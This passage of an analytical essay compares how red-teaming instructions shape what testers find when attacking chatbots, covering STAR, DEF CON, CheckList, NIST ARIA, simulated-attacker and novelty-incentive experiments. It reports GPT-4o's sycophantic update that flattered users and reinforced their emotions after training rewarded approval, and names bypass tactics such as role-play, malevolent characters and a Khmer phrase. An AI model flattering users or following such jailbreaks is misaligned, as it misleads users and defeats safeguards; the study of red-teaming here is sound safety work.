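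These testers still recorded other failures when given guided instructions. After each conversation, they marked on a form whether the chatbot had broken the assigned rule or any other rule. An appendix table, whose row labels are ambiguous, appears to show that the chatbot broke some rule in 35% to 41% of the conversations about demographic groups, but the assigned rule in only 26% to 29%. If that reading is right, the chatbot broke only rules that the tester had not been told to attack in roughly a quarter of the successful attacks. However, the other rules all came from the same safety policy, so the form had no obvious place to record a failure outside that policy.

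### Where the conversations went

To compare coverage, Weidinger and colleagues randomly sampled up to 4,000 conversations from each of four datasets. The first was STAR's own, the second came from Anthropic's 2022 crowdworker exercise, and the third came from a public contest at the hacking conference DEF CON in August 2023. The fourth consisted of real conversations from 2023 in which users of a proprietary chatbot flagged its behavior as undesirable.

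Software then converted each conversation into a long list of numbers, with similar conversations getting similar numbers, and used these lists to plot each conversation as a point on a flat map. Another program grouped nearby points into 20 clusters, and reviewers agreed on a label for each, such as "Math" or "Racism".

The coverage claim is based mainly on a visual inspection of this map, where STAR's points seem to spread about as widely as those of the other exercises. The paper also gives the number of conversations in each cluster, which allows a more exact check.

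| | STAR | Anthropic | DEF CON | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the sample | 3,976 | 3,767 | 3,883 | 3,165 |
| Share in the three largest clusters | 56% | 52% | 43% | 55% |
| Clusters with at least 1% of the sample | 13 | 14 | 16 | 17 |
| Share in the two clusters on gender and race bias | 42% | 6% | 3% | 4% |
| Share in the clusters on advice, images and software, and inability to respond | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 49% |

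STAR's conversations were clearly more concentrated than DEF CON's but only slightly more than Anthropic's. The gap between STAR and Anthropic is too small to matter, since a cut-off of 0.8% instead of 1% would give STAR 15 clusters, Anthropic 14 and DEF CON 17. The counts therefore fit the claim that Anthropic's looser instructions brought no clear gain in breadth, although DEF CON's conversations did range more widely than STAR's.

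Concentrating on a few topics can be useful when a developer wants to know something specific, such as whether a model treats demographic groups differently. STAR's three largest clusters concern gender bias, racism and medical topics, which reflect what the instructions asked for. A team using Anthropic's instructions would have needed about seven times as many conversations to get the same number on gender and race bias.

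Nearly half of the conversations that users flagged fall into three clusters that all three exercises barely covered: requests for advice and recommendations, image analysis and software, and cases where the chatbot couldn't respond. Only 102 of the 11,626 red-team conversations in the samples fall into these clusters. The cluster on images and software contains 426 flagged conversations and 12 from red teamers, none of them from STAR.

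DEF CON came closest to the flagged conversations overall. One can measure the overlap between two datasets by adding up the smaller of their two percentages in each cluster, which gives 100% if the distributions are identical. DEF CON overlaps with the flagged conversations by 45%, STAR by 31% and Anthropic by 30%. More than half of DEF CON's lead comes from a single cluster made up largely of refusals.

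### What the clusters can and cannot show

The counts show what people and chatbots talked about, including in conversations where the chatbot did nothing wrong. A thousand conversations about racism might contain fifty types of failure, one, or none. Testers who cover more clusters have more chances to find different failures, but they may spend too little time on each cluster to find any.

The choice of clusters affects which topics seem neglected. In another analysis of Anthropic's data, for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, reviewers gave each of 1,000 attacks up to two of 20 tags. The most common tags were discrimination, hate speech and incitement to violence, followed by non-violent unethical behaviour and bullying. In STAR's analysis, the largest groups of Anthropic conversations were requests for help with malicious acts, sexually explicit creative writing, and crime.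 The reviewers tagged attacks on only two of the models, which may explain part of the difference. But the same conversation can also count as crime in one scheme and violence in another, and neither scheme is the correct one.

The three exercises differed in their models, testers, interfaces and incentives as well as their instructions. STAR's red teamers, for example, couldn't upload documents, so they couldn't have tested some everyday uses under any instructions. Weidinger and colleagues add that their software may have picked up differences in the models' writing style as well as in topic. Experiments that vary only the instructions, such as those of Feffer and colleagues, avoid most of these problems.

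The flagged conversations are also an imperfect list of real failures. Users flag what annoys them, including unhelpful replies that a safety team would not count as harmful, and they miss errors they can't recognise. The 49% is therefore not the share of harmful failures that red teamers missed. Still, it suggests that test teams could use complaints from ordinary use to decide where to look next, particularly when the complaints concern something as common as advice or code.

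### How open-ended were the other two exercises?

Weidinger and colleagues point out that the Anthropic and DEF CON conversations clustered in areas that were not key targets, particularly malicious use and the release of personal information. They take this as a sign that testers with looser instructions drift towards familiar or easy attacks. For DEF CON, a simpler explanation is that the instructions led testers to these areas.

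The contest drew 2,244 people over two and a half days. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, they tested models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the summary of the organisers' report, by Victor Storchan and colleagues. The summary describes a "jeopardy-style" contest on 21 topics, which the analysis grouped into factuality, bias, misdirection and cybersecurity.

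The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, give the wording of all 21 challenges. For example, participants had to get a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, do a calculation wrongly, or invent a US law. Only two challenges asked for a "harmful response" without naming a kind of failure, and they accounted for 1,321 of the 17,469 conversations, or about 8%.

The next table pairs the five largest DEF CON clusters with the challenges that seem closest to them. The pairing is approximate because the clusters and challenges come from different analyses.

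| Cluster | Share of the DEF CON sample | Closest challenges | Share of all DEF CON conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and AI training | 18% | Claim to be human; claim a professional qualification | 12% |
| Personal and financial data, celebrities | 13% | Reveal the credit card number | 13% |
| Passwords and account security | 12% | Grant administrator access; give bad security advice | 11% |
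| Facts and public interest topics | 10% | False information on politics, economics, law or citizens' rights | 11% |
| Maths | 9% | Do a calculation wrongly | 10% |

The close match suggests that participants mostly attempted the challenges they were given. At least some of the attempts to extract personal data, which Weidinger and colleagues treat as drift, were responses to the most popular challenge. DEF CON was therefore a guided exercise with a wide range of targets. It probably covered more clusters than STAR because its organisers listed more kinds of failure. Similarly, the usability teams that set more tasks found more problems.

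DEF CON's participants could pick their own challenges. The credit card challenge drew 2,350 conversations, while the least popular, on "overcorrection", drew only 191. The overcorrection challenge required participants to show that a model answered similar questions differently for a majority and a minority group, which took more work than extracting a credit card number. People competing for points may avoid such tasks, so listing a harm doesn't ensure that anyone tests it thoroughly. STAR avoids this problem by assigning the targets.

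The challenges set what to look for but let participants choose their own methods, which led to a finding that no challenge had named. According to the summary that OODA Loop reprints, the most successful strategies looked much like ordinary use. Asking for a story or a role-play worked, as did speaking with authority about a subject, which could lead a model to agree with something false. People who mention their opinions or personal details while asking an innocent question might therefore get the answer they want to hear rather than a correct one.

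AI Village, one of the groups behind the contest, describes it in *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* as a search for single examples of bad behaviour. The group writes that such a search can show where to look but does not properly evaluate a model. The group's next event, in August 2024, was closer to open-ended testing. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes it as an "open-ended bug bounty" in which 495 hackers tested the Open Language Model from the Allen Institute for AI. Participants earned cash by showing that the model's public documentation needed more information about its purpose, abilities or hazards. The event took place too late to be included in STAR's comparison.

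Anthropic's 2022 exercise was arguably more open-ended, although its four example topics all concerned crime or offensive and inappropriate talk. Three clusters on crime, malicious acts, and drugs and explosives contain 45% of Anthropic's conversations, and a fourth on sexually explicit creative writing contains another 16%. The examples may have steered people, as the lists in the survey experiments did. But many people told to make a chatbot misbehave would try crime and sex first anyway. Without a group that saw no examples, we can't tell these explanations apart.

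Other features of the exercise may also have narrowed its coverage. About 50 of the 324 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Most workers were paid per set of five conversations, which rewarded speed, and some reused a template that asked for an insulting term for one group after another. The instructions also encouraged workers to stay within their own tolerance for upsetting material, which may help explain why child abuse, self-harm and sexual exploitation were among the less common tags. A developer that needs those areas tested may have to ask willing specialists.

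*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* reports two kinds of attack that its workers missed, although the instructions ruled out neither. The models had learned partly from computer code, yet the researchers saw no requests for harmful code among almost 39,000 attacks. They note that they could have mentioned such attacks in the instructions, but kept the instructions less prescriptive to encourage creativity, and add, "It is unclear how to strike the right balance." An extra example topic would have had little downside here. Staff testing the models informally also found a successful method that was missing from the dataset, which was to ask the model to play a malevolent character.

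The same data also support leaving testers free to choose what to try. Reviewers often chose the tag "Other", even though the researchers had drawn up the 20 tags partly by reading the 100 most harmful conversations. Testers were evidently attempting things the list did not cover. The researchers suggest combining the two approaches, with some testing based on a list of known attack types and some left open so that new types can emerge.

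### When a list broadened the search

An older and much smaller experiment in *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro et al., 2020) varied the instructions more directly. The paper proposed CheckList, a testing method that gives testers a list of general language abilities a model should have, such as handling negation, recognising synonyms and understanding the order of events. Testers then write simple examples for each ability, and software templates can multiply an example by changing its names or adjectives.

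The researchers asked 18 people with experience in language technology to spend two hours testing a model that judged whether two questions meant the same thing. They told everyone to explore different abilities of the model. They gave six people no further help, six the list, and six both the list and the templates.

| Average per person | No list | List | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
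| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

People with the list found two and a half times as many bugs as people without it. Adding the templates made little difference to the number of bugs found, although it let people try far more examples in each test. Participants rated the severity of their own bugs, but a separate rater who had written no tests gave nearly identical ratings.

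The result for abilities tested is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers counted abilities using the same list they had given to two of the groups. Someone without the list who tested something it didn't mention would have gained little credit for breadth. The bug counts don't have this problem. With only six people per group, the size of the effect is uncertain, but the averages are far enough apart that chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

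This seems to contradict the experiments in which lists narrowed people's attention, probably because the lists contained different kinds of items. CheckList names broad abilities that apply to nearly any language task, and testers work out how each might fail. The unaided participants tested almost nothing but typos, vocabulary and synonyms. They would have understood negation or the difference between "before" and "after", but they didn't think to test them. As in the code-review experiment, naming a target helped people use knowledge they already had.

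Participants who had the list also came up with tests that the researchers had not thought of. In a separate five-hour session, a Microsoft team used CheckList on its own commercial model, which detects positive and negative opinions. The team had already tested the model extensively, but it found many unknown bugs and proposed new abilities to test, such as coping with both single sentences and whole paragraphs. There was no comparison session without the list, so some of these discoveries may have come from five hours of concentrated effort rather than from the list.

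*Beyond Accuracy* tested for mistakes on a narrow task, where the right answer is usually clear. A chatbot can fail in many more ways, and a list of its abilities is unlikely to be as complete as one for a narrow task. Still, the experiment suggests that a list of harm categories will broaden a search more if its headings are general and cover areas that testers tend to forget. For example, adding the heading "Advice that people act on" might widen coverage more than adding a third subcategory of hate speech.

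### Adding ordinary use

Neither guided nor open-ended red teaming covered much of what bothers everyday users, so it makes sense to observe ordinary use as well. NIST does this in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, which tests each application in three ways. According to NIST's *ARIA Red Teamer Orientation*, automated sessions first check whether the application has the abilities and safeguards its developer claims. Red teamers then try to make it fail, and field testers use it under conditions meant to resemble normal life.

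ARIA's three pilot scenarios are a travel planner that should not invent facts, a television guide that should not reveal spoilers, and a meal-planning assistant. As an invented example, suppose a user tells the meal planner about a nut allergy. An automated session might check that it leaves nuts out of a recipe, and a red teamer might try to talk it into including them. A field tester would just plan some meals, and might discover that the shopping list includes a sauce containing nuts. Field testing could therefore reveal failures that neither a script writer nor an attacker had in mind.

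The red-team level mixes guided and open-ended instructions. NIST names the failure to aim for in each scenario and suggests strategies, such as fill-in-the-blank prompts for extracting spoilers. It also encourages testers to try situations that the "test packets" do not explicitly cover. The packets define safe and unsafe behaviour for each application, and assessors use their criteria to judge the results from all three levels. A tester who tries other situations may therefore find something that the criteria don't cover. The same could happen in field testing, so adding ordinary use broadens what people encounter more than what assessors can count.

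ARIA's measures include the number and types of vulnerabilities as well as the attack success rate, so they could in principle show how varied the failures were.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak et al., 2025), a workshop paper, describes the red-team level of the ARIA pilot and two other public exercises, all held in late 2024. For the ARIA pilot, 457 US residents enrolled to attack three language models in September and October. The paper explains how the exercises worked but doesn't report how many failures people found or of what types. It therefore can't show whether ordinary use revealed failures that red teamers missed, which is the most useful thing we could learn about coverage from ARIA's design.

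Kennedy and colleagues argue that testing inside companies favours harm categories that developers create over ones users might suggest. They also think popular lists of harms are too general for most real settings. Public exercises can bring in people with different experiences, but the organisers still have to decide what those people should test. In all three ARIA scenarios, participants received the targets in advance.

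The second exercise took place in October 2024 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and computer security. Red teamers attacked office software using six risk categories from a published NIST list, and they also judged how useful the list was for red teaming. Asking for that judgment is an easy way to learn about blind spots, because people who have just tried to fit their findings under six headings are well placed to say what didn't fit. However, the choice of testers may have limited what it could reveal. They came from the 30 highest scorers in the ARIA pilot, so they had already done well at meeting goals set by someone else.

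For the third exercise, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recruited people from nine countries to look for cultural bias in their own languages as well as in English. IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026) describes one comparison between languages from a later challenge. Getting a model to reveal protected information in English took 58 techniques and more than an hour. In Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, the question "Do you know any special words?" worked immediately. IMDA suggests that the model was trained on less Khmer and did not recognise that "special words" and "protected information" meant the same thing. This is a single early observation, but a team told to test only in English would have reported a fairly strong safeguard.

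## What do controlled experiments on red-team instructions show?

A controlled experiment changes only the instructions, so it can isolate their effect, which the comparison of STAR with earlier exercises could not do. Feffer and colleagues published one in 2026 that used AI models as the attackers. Three economists in Germany had already run two experiments with human testers in 2025, but they changed the testers' pay and on-screen feedback along with the task.

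In all of these experiments, software scored the target model's replies. The results therefore show how instructions affect both where testers look and whether they get the model to fail, but not whether a person would have noticed or reported the failure.

### Forty-five versions of the instructions

Feffer and colleagues started with the five real texts from Anthropic, Meta, KAIST, Gray Swan and UK AISI. They had a language model rewrite each text for a different harm while keeping its structure. The researchers took the harms from a published classification and named each one at three levels of detail.

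| Harm domain | Broad | Narrower | Narrower, plus a specific request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Loss of control over one's decisions, identity or work | Misuse of copyright, trademarks or patents | Reproduce a long passage from the novel *Snow Crash* |
| Physical | Injury or damage to property | Loss of life | Explain how to make a particular poison |
| Psychological | Damage to mental health | Self-harm | Describe a way to injure oneself |

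The team combined five texts, three domains and three levels to make 45 instructions. They used texts written for people because instructions for AI attackers are tied to the surrounding software, which makes it hard to change one feature at a time.

The same attacker model wrote 100 starting prompts for each instruction. These did not work when sent unchanged, so an existing automated method rewrote them repeatedly to get past the target's safeguards. The team made 22,500 attempts across five target models, and 20,812 produced usable results. All five models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and most are small. Another AI model scored each reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

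| Success rate | Autonomy | Physical | Psychological | All domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm named broadly | 19.2% | 14.6% | 20.7% | 18.3% |
| Harm named more narrowly | 18.9% | 13.1% | 16.0% | 16.1% |
| Specific request added | 15.3% | 12.5% | 22.7% | 17.3% |
| Text with examples | 25.3% | 18.4% | 20.7% | 21.7% |
| Text without examples | 12.9% | 10.4% | 19.1% | 14.4% |
| Text with harm definitions | 15.8% | 13.8% | 15.5% | 15.1% |
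| Text without harm definitions | 19.2% | 13.3% | 22.6% | 18.7% |
| Short text | 16.9% | 10.9% | 24.3% | 18.0% |
| Medium text | 15.9% | 13.3% | 15.1% | 14.9% |
| Long text | 19.9% | 15.7% | 23.2% | 19.2% |

To check whether chance could explain these differences, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts whether an attempt succeeds from the instruction's level of detail, examples, definitions and length. The model gives each target, harm domain and source text its own baseline, so that an easily broken target does not distort the comparison. The researchers then removed one instruction feature at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. Removing length worsened them most. The effect of definitions was only just statistically significant, since chance alone would produce a result that strong about one time in 24.

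The test probably makes all four results look more certain than they are. It treats the 100 attempts from one instruction as independent, but an odd phrase in that instruction can affect all of them. Running more attempts gives a more precise success rate for these 45 instructions but does little to predict what would happen with another 45.

### Does naming the harm more precisely help?

The average success rate across all domains fell by about two percentage points at the middle level of detail, then partly recovered. The pattern differed among the three domains. The rate fell with each increase in detail for autonomy and physical harm, but for psychological harm it fell and then rose above its starting point.

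Only the dip for psychological harm appears on all five target models. For autonomy harm, the rate fell at each step on just two. For physical harm, added detail lowered the rate on GLM-5.2 from 13.9% to 5.3% but raised it on Mistral-Small from 11.5% to 15.7%.

Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe physical danger triggers refusals in a heavily guarded model such as GLM-5.2, while vaguer requests get past its filters. This is plausible, but some of the vaguer requests were also for milder things. In the published samples, starting prompts written under the broadest instruction on physical harm ranged from breaking into a house to making a chemical weapon, while almost all of those written under the most specific instruction concerned ways to kill people. A developer who wants to know whether a model will help someone make a poison learns more from a low success rate on that question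 than from a higher rate on a mixture of questions.

The experiment also can't fully separate the level of detail from the subject. It used one harm at each level in each domain, so the comparison rests on nine descriptions. In the autonomy domain, the "narrower" instruction moved from controlling people's decisions to infringing copyright, which many people would consider a different topic. A stronger test would describe many harms, each at all three levels of detail.

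### Are examples good and definitions bad?

Instructions with examples produced successful attacks about 1.5 times as often as those without. Their success rate was higher in 13 of the 15 combinations of target model and harm domain, although the difference was small for psychological harm. The paper's explanation is that an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate, while a definition sets a boundary that may make the attacker or target more likely to refuse.

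However, only the Anthropic and UK AISI texts came with examples, and only the Meta and UK AISI texts came with definitions. The researchers did not add or remove examples, so each comparison is between two source texts and three others, and any other difference between the two groups could explain the results. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

The published averages allow a rough estimate of how much the texts differed. UK AISI's text is in both the "with examples" pair and the "with definitions" pair, so if each source text had about the same number of usable attempts, the difference between the pairs' averages (21.7% and 15.1%) must come from Anthropic's text and Meta's. Each average covers two texts, so the gap between these two is double the 6.6-point difference. Attacks based on Anthropic's text therefore succeeded about 13 percentage points more often than attacks based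 on Meta's, which is larger than the overall gap for any of the four features.

Meta's text had other drawbacks. Besides banning offensive wording and long messages, it told testers to ignore spelling and grammar mistakes when marking replies. A person would understand that this rule is about marking, but the attacker model, given a version about copyright, produced the starting prompt "grammatically incorrect sentence about infringement". Another of its prompts for Meta's text was just "mental health".

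Gray Swan's text, written for professionals breaking into a computer network, also transferred badly. One version led the attacker to ask a chatbot to check whether a roof hatch could be opened without a key. Gray Swan's text has neither examples nor definitions, so its poor results lowered the average for texts without examples.

The labels are also doubtful. The researchers based them on the five original texts, but the model that rewrote those texts received a definition of the harm every time. The copyright versions of the Anthropic and KAIST texts both include that definition but are labeled as having none. A rewritten Meta text mentions the *Snow Crash* passage as an example but is labeled as having no examples. The study therefore compares texts with more and fewer of these features, and the true effects could be larger or smaller than reported.

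This result therefore doesn't justify removing harm definitions from instructions for people. People also use definitions to recognise and report failures, whereas in the simulations an AI judge with its own criteria did this. The security instruction that helped the code reviewers also included a definition. The case for including examples is somewhat better, but survey experiments suggest that examples also draw people's attention away from whatever the examples omit, an effect the simulations did not measure.

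The dip for medium-length instructions may have a similar cause, since many of them came from the Meta and Gray Swan texts, which suited the task badly. Those texts are the second and third shortest of the original five, and the two texts with examples are the longest. The paper instead proposes that short instructions leave the attacker free to use what it already knows, long ones supply useful context, and medium ones restrict the attacker without helping enough. After the statistical model controlled for the other features, short instructions did better than long ones, the reverse of their order in the raw averages.

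### What counted as a success

The success rate gives equal weight to very different failures. The judge counted as successes both a reply that filled in a branding form with Red Bull's name and logo and a story that explained how to extract a deadly poison. An instruction that produced many trademark violations could therefore score higher than one that produced a few dangerous recipes.

Some starting prompts had little to do with the assigned harm. Those based on UK AISI's text included a question about climate change, a request for a coffee-shop logo and, in a run meant to cover copyright, a request to describe how to make an illegal drug. Such prompts lower the success rate if the target answers them harmlessly, and may raise it if the answer is harmful in a way the instruction didn't cover.

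The success rate also doesn't measure how many types of failure an instruction uncovered. Suppose an instruction with examples gets 22 successes that all copy the examples, and one without examples gets 14 successes of ten different types. The instruction without examples reveals more about the model, even though its success rate is lower.

Feffer and colleagues give some evidence that instructions change the content of attacks as well as their success. They compared selected pairs of attacks with the same target and harm. In one pair about self-harm, Gray Swan's text led to an attack that cast the target as a forum moderator searching for distressed members, while Anthropic's text led to one that cast it as a therapist answering a distressed client. Hand-picked pairs can show that such changes happen, but not how common they are or which instructions give the widest variety. The team offers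 its full set of attacks and replies to researchers on request, and they could use it to sort the successes into failure types.

This experiment does not establish the paper's claim that coverage is largely a design decision, because the simulations measured how often attackers succeeded under each instruction. Testing the claim would require giving attackers one harm to look for and counting how often they found others.

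### How much do instructions matter compared with the model?

Feffer and colleagues compare how much three choices typically shift the odds of success. Changing the harm domain typically multiplied the odds by 1.24, and changing the target model by 1.31. Changing the source text typically multiplied them by 1.16, after adjusting for the text's length, examples and definitions.

If attacks succeed 17% of the time, multiplying the odds by 1.24 raises the rate to about 20%, and multiplying them by 1.31 raises it to about 21%. The paper concludes that the choice of harm matters nearly as much as the choice of model. But the estimates come from only three domains and five models, so either could easily change with a different selection.

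The figure of 1.24 also describes what attackers had to look for, not how the instructions worded the request. Some harms are easier to elicit than others, however well the instructions are written, so a report's overall success rate depends partly on which harms the organisers chose. Rewording a request for the same harm might not have as large an effect.

When the researchers added a sixth target, a proprietary frontier model that they do not name, the typical effect of changing the target rose from 1.31 to about 5.7, because the new model resisted attacks far better than the other five. A shift of that size would take a success rate of 17% down to about 3.5%, or up to about 54%. The choice of harm mattered nearly as much as the choice of model only when all the models were about equally easy to break.

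The full statistical model explains about 10% of the variation in whether attempts succeed, and the four features of the instructions account for about 6% on their own. Such low figures are normal when predicting individual successes and failures. Success rates of 21.7% and 14.4% would give 217 and 144 successes per 1,000 attempts. A developer would notice that difference, even though knowing which instruction an attempt used would barely help predict whether it succeeded.

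### Repeating the test with a frontier model

The frontier model served as a target in one repetition and as the attacker in another. Attacks on it succeeded less often than attacks on the open models. In the 4,153 attempts on the frontier model alone, definitions, level of detail and examples still had statistically significant effects, though the last two were only narrowly significant, and length had no significant effect. All four features still appeared to matter when the researchers combined these attempts with the original ones, but the original attempts made up 83% of the combined data, so that result was likely regardless of the frontier model's results.

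For the other repetition, a version of the frontier model rewrote the instructions and created the attacks. Success rates rose, and length and level of detail again had clear effects. However, the effects of examples and definitions were no longer significant under the original statistical model. Chance alone would produce results that strong about one time in 12 for examples and more than one time in six for definitions.

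Both effects became highly significant after the researchers removed the separate baseline for each source text. They justify this by noting that examples and definitions never vary within a source text, so the baseline and the two features can account for the same differences. But removing the baseline does not separate their effects, because differences that come from anything else in the five texts may then be attributed to the features. The original result, with the baseline included, is more cautious and leaves the effects of examples and definitions unproven for this attacker.

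The same repetition better supports the broader idea that wording matters. The variation between source texts that the measured features could not explain was about ten times as large as with the weaker attacker. Typically, this variation shifted the odds by a factor of about 1.6, up from 1.16. This may be because a more capable attacker follows the details of its instructions more closely. If so, the choice of text will matter more as attackers improve, though nobody yet knows which details are responsible.

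Feffer and colleagues write that simulations are no substitute for research with people, and they hope their simulations will encourage such research. A person can recognise that a rule makes no sense for the task, and can ask what it means or ignore it. People also get bored, remember what they have already tried and sometimes leave the plan to investigate something surprising.

### Paying people to find something new

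In *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming*, the economists Rehse, Valet and Walter (2025) ran experiments with people to see whether paying for novelty would lead testers to find different failures, since testers working separately tend to find the same ones. The paper is an unfinished draft that gives the number of participants as "over 200" in some places and as 521 and 554 in another. The final figures, for 1,075 people in two experiments, are in a dissertation chapter by the same researchers, published in Walter (2026), *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems*.

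The participants were US residents recruited online. Each held three conversations with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a small model with loose safeguards that was also one of the targets in the simulations. Their instructions set a narrow goal, to make the model produce harassing replies, but allowed any topic or tactic.

Software gave every reply a harassment score from 0 to 1. It also converted replies into lists of numbers, as in the STAR comparison, and scored each reply's novelty by its distance from the most similar earlier reply in the same group. Replies from the current conversation did not count, so people could keep refining an idea without lowering their novelty scores.

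The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two groups. The comparison group saw only a harassment score, and their bonus depended on the most harassing reply in each conversation. The researchers asked the novelty group to get replies that were both harassing and new. This group saw a harassment score and a novelty score, and their bonus depended on the product of the two.

Multiplying by a novelty score below 1 cuts people's pay, which might make them try less hard, so the second experiment added 1 to the score before multiplying. A reply with a harassment score of 0.8 and a novelty score of 0.4 earned 80% of the standard bonus in the comparison group. In the novelty group, it earned 32% in the first experiment and 112% in the second.

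| Average of each person's best replies | First experiment: comparison | First experiment: novelty | Second experiment: comparison | Second experiment: novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment score | 0.222 | 0.160 | 0.241 | 0.187 |
| Novelty score | 0.370 | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.358 |
| Combined score | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.079 |

The novelty group's combined score was about 20% lower in both experiments, although the researchers had predicted it would be higher. The group's replies were clearly less harassing and barely more novel.

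Walter describes the fall in the combined score as statistically significant in both experiments, but this overstates the evidence. Chance would produce a gap that large in either direction about one time in 20 in the first experiment and one time in 14 in the second. The fall is significant in both only if one tests solely for a fall, and the researchers had predicted a rise. Still, the two experiments agree closely, and the fall in harassment in each is well beyond what chance would usually produce. There is strong evidence against a large benefit from this incentive and moderate evidence that it does harm.

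The novelty group explored slightly more than the comparison group. Its members' own messages were 0.3% farther from the group's average message in the first experiment and 0.2% farther in the second. These differences are statistically significant but too small to matter much by themselves.

### Why the incentive backfired

Lower pay does not seem to explain the drop in the combined score. In the first experiment, the novelty group sent fewer messages per conversation than the comparison group (8.5 compared with 9.3), which might reflect lower effort. In the second, the novelty group could earn more than the comparison group and sent about as many messages, but the combined score still fell.

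However, adding 1 to the novelty score in the second experiment changed the level of pay and also weakened the reward for novelty. Raising novelty from 0.35 to 0.45 increased the bonus by 29% in the first experiment but by only 7% in the second. The results were still similar, which suggests that simply having a second goal and a second score to watch may have caused much of the damage.

This fits Walter's explanation that pursuing two goals at once divided people's attention. The experiments with radiologists and surgeons are also consistent with it, since an extra task made people notice less. As further evidence, the chapter shows that the novelty group's replies were less harassing on average even when both groups used the same tactics. For example, when people promoted violence or asked for violent instructions, the average harassment score in the first experiment was 0.35 in the comparison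 group and 0.23 in the novelty group.

But nobody measured attention directly, and other explanations are possible. Participants in the novelty group used hate speech in 37% of conversations in the first experiment, compared with 46% in the comparison group, and the difference was similar in the second experiment. They may have avoided this obvious approach because others had already used it, then failed to find a replacement that worked. In that case, the incentive worked as intended, but participants lacked the skill to benefit from it.

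The novelty incentive looks better when only harassing replies are counted, meaning those with a harassment score of at least 0.5. Their average novelty was higher in the novelty group, at 0.425 compared with 0.406 in the first experiment and 0.419 compared with 0.403 in the second. Walter takes this as evidence that novelty incentives can work if organisers first set a minimum level of harm.

That conclusion needs caution. Random assignment made the two groups comparable as a whole, but the novelty group may still have had a different mix of people and conversations above the cut-off. A group with a higher average also didn't necessarily find more distinct failures in total. For example, 10 harassing replies with an average novelty of 0.42 could include fewer distinct failures than 15 with an average of 0.40.

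The novelty score measures differences in meaning and wording, which are not necessarily differences in failure type. In Walter's example, an insult in the style of a tweet and one in the form of a chant or slogan would count as different discoveries, though a developer might fix both with the same change. Because every bonus depended on harassment, a reply that gave dangerous medical advice would have earned almost nothing, however new it was. The experiments tested whether people can find more variety within one harm category, so they provide little evidence about whether people would find failures outside it.

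Rehse and colleagues also report in their draft that the novelty group produced more combined score per euro of bonus in the first experiment. The pay rule largely guarantees this result. Replies in the novelty group had an average novelty score of about 0.37, so a reply earned little more than a third of what it would have earned in the comparison group. In the second experiment, where the rule paid more for the same reply, the novelty group produced less combined score per euro.

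### What the comparison group did with its freedom

The most common tactics in both groups were hate speech, insults and promoting violence. People apparently expected abuse to make the model abusive in return. These tactics had only modest success, with average harassment scores of about 0.19 to 0.35 in the first experiment. Role-play scored 0.52 in the comparison group, and asking for more or nastier examples scored 0.55, but people used both less often.

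Walter concludes that organisers should train testers in effective tactics. This makes sense if the tactics caused the higher scores, but participants chose their own tactics, and the order of events may explain part of the difference. Testers usually ask for a nastier version only after the model has said something nasty, so conversations that include this request would score highly even if the request had no effect. Role-play is less open to this objection because testers can use it from the start, though more skilled testers may be more likely to think of it.

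The chapter also reports that the half of participants who earned the most produced nearly all of the combined score, and recommends selecting skilled testers. Earnings depended on the same scores, so the top half was bound to come out ahead, but the result does show how little the other half contributed. Many people who understood the goal, passed a five-question check on the rules and had a financial reason to succeed still got almost no harassing replies from a weakly guarded model. Help with methods might add more findings from testers like these than a longer list of harms or a request to be original, but neither experiment gave anyone that help.

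## Which failures do harm categories and scope limits leave out?

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Three days after completing the release, it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

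The update had generally scored well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users on the old one. OpenAI's safety tests mostly concerned harm by malicious users, although they also covered the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, and its published rules for the model's behaviour explicitly discouraged sycophancy.

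OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, in close to open-ended sessions it informally calls "vibe checks". Some testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI gave these impressions less weight than the favourable numbers and launched the update. The testers had partly noticed the failure but had no category to report it under.

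The users' approval was weaker evidence than it looked, because the update's training had rewarded the model partly for thumbs-up ratings, and OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would tend to do well in both the training and the tests.

The decision is easier to criticise in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine, so we can't tell how reliable their unease is. Afterwards, it promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process and to let volunteers try some new versions early. It also promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement. These changes would add a category and give more weight to observations that fit no category.

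### Categories start from harms people already know

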